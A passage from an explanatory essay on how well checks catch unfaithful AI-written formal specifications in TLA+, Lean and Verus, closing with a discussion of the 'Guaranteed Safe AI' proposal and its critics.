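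The team later reran the test with newer models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?* reports that most of them scored near 100% on syntax, but leading models averaged about 46% on whether their descriptions matched the code and 41% on whether they had the right properties. Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper got leader election wrong. When a server changes its vote, the real program overwrites the old vote, but Claude's version kept both, as many textbook examples do, so it could count votes that no longer existed. In another case, Claude's description of the database Etcd was the one in the appendix of the research paper on Etcd's underlying algorithm.

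The same team has since built an agent, Specula, that gets full scores on matching the code and on the required properties. That is a big improvement, but the scores cover only the behaviour the researchers recorded and the properties they listed.

### What each check misses

Other checks are usually judged against human review, but reviewers make mistakes and disagree. Three reviewers gave the matrix theorem 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. On the 69 rejected translations that Zhang and colleagues used to test their automatic review, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Lean later showed that the majority of reviewers had approved at least three wrong translations. Careful review is also slow. Four experts spent about eight person-months on the 460 pairs in the study by Feng and colleagues.

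Language-model judges are much faster but miss errors too. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones that had compiled. Judges also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. One trained for the task was right 86.4% of the time on an existing benchmark and 75% on statements from Patel and colleagues' graduate textbooks. Adding a second judge is of limited help because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

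Back-translation, which turns the formal statement into ordinary language again, can omit a detail that matters. If someone translates the Kimina theorem back as "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", the translation leaves out the natural-number declaration and matches the faulty step exactly. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a related check for software, in which a model writes a plain-language description of a program and the description passes if a model can rebuild an equivalent program from it. A description that includes a bug from the original program can still pass.

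A formal equivalence check avoids this vagueness by having a prover derive each of two formal statements from the other. But in ordinary logic, any two provable statements imply each other, so 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful check must therefore also confirm that the proof uses the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues applied such a check, BEq, to 183 pairs of accepted translations. It proved 113 pairs equivalent and couldn't settle the other 70, some of which may also be equivalent.

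Checking equivalence also requires a trusted reference statement, and that reference may be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared generated Verus specifications with the references that came with 762 programming tasks. They flagged 61 references as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had not matched the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

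Semantic probes don't need a reference. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, have a language model read the original text and propose small statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. Lean then tests whether they follow from the formal version. For the shortest-list function, a good probe would be "the result belongs to the collection", which should follow but doesn't. Their method caught 89.6% of faulty translations and raised false alarms on 3.0% of correct ones, while a language-model judge caught 63.3%. The probes need formalizing too, so a model's misreading of the text could end up in both the probes and the translation. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that some differences in convention don't change the result of any probe. They also define faithfulness as provable equivalence, which would accept 2 + 2 = 4 as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. In practice,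 a 30-second limit on each test prevents most absurdities of this kind.

Running a specification on examples is useful because each failure comes with a concrete case that anyone can inspect. Wang and colleagues altered correct specifications in 943 known ways. The examples exposed 81.8% of the alterations but none of the 72 that made the requirements on the output too strict. Suppose a function may return any of several equally short lists, and the existing program always returns the first. A specification that requires the first will pass every test based on that program, although it would reject other correct programs. Examples also can't cover situations that never occurred. In one of the TLA+ tests, the recordings contained no use of a certain kind of lock, so the researchers learned nothing about that part of the description.

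Passing several checks is better evidence than passing one, but it still leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 specifications from models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, each accompanying a program that Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% also passed the example tests, a comparison with the reference and a check for empty conditions. The check for empty conditions is easy to run and would have caught the theorem about 3ˣ = 5 at once, but it flagged only 104 of the specifications, because most faulty specifications do impose conditions, but not quite the right ones.

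### Properties nobody can yet formalize

All of these checks assume that a correct formal statement exists and that somebody could write it with enough care. For some requirements, nobody knows how to write one. "Do no harm", for example, would need a definition that also works in unforeseen situations.

The most ambitious plan to rely on formal specifications anyway is "Guaranteed Safe AI". David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to come with a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least prove a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They consider testing inadequate for powerful systems because it can't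 rule out dangerous behaviour.

A specification can be stricter than necessary, as long as it rules out the dangerous cases and leaves the system useful, so it doesn't have to formalize everything people value. For a machine that makes DNA to order, a proof could establish that the software never produces any sequence on a fixed list. But people want it never to produce anything that makes them ill, and to state that formally they would need a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body.

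Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches it, so at best it can guarantee something about a rough approximation. He does not expect AI to solve this problem in time, because he thinks an AI able to build much better models of the physical world would already be dangerous.

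Critics can at least see which assumptions to attack in an explicit world model, which they can't do with a list of passed tests. But the TLA+ results suggest that the model would be hard to get right. Claude misdescribed ZooKeeper's elections even though it had the source code, and the researchers found the mistake by comparing the description with the running program. Disease and politics have no source code to consult, and people could only compare a model of them with events after they happened. The proposal seems most promising for systems with narrow, well-understood surroundings, such as a program in a sandbox, where "never write outside this folder" is easy to formalize and close to what people want.
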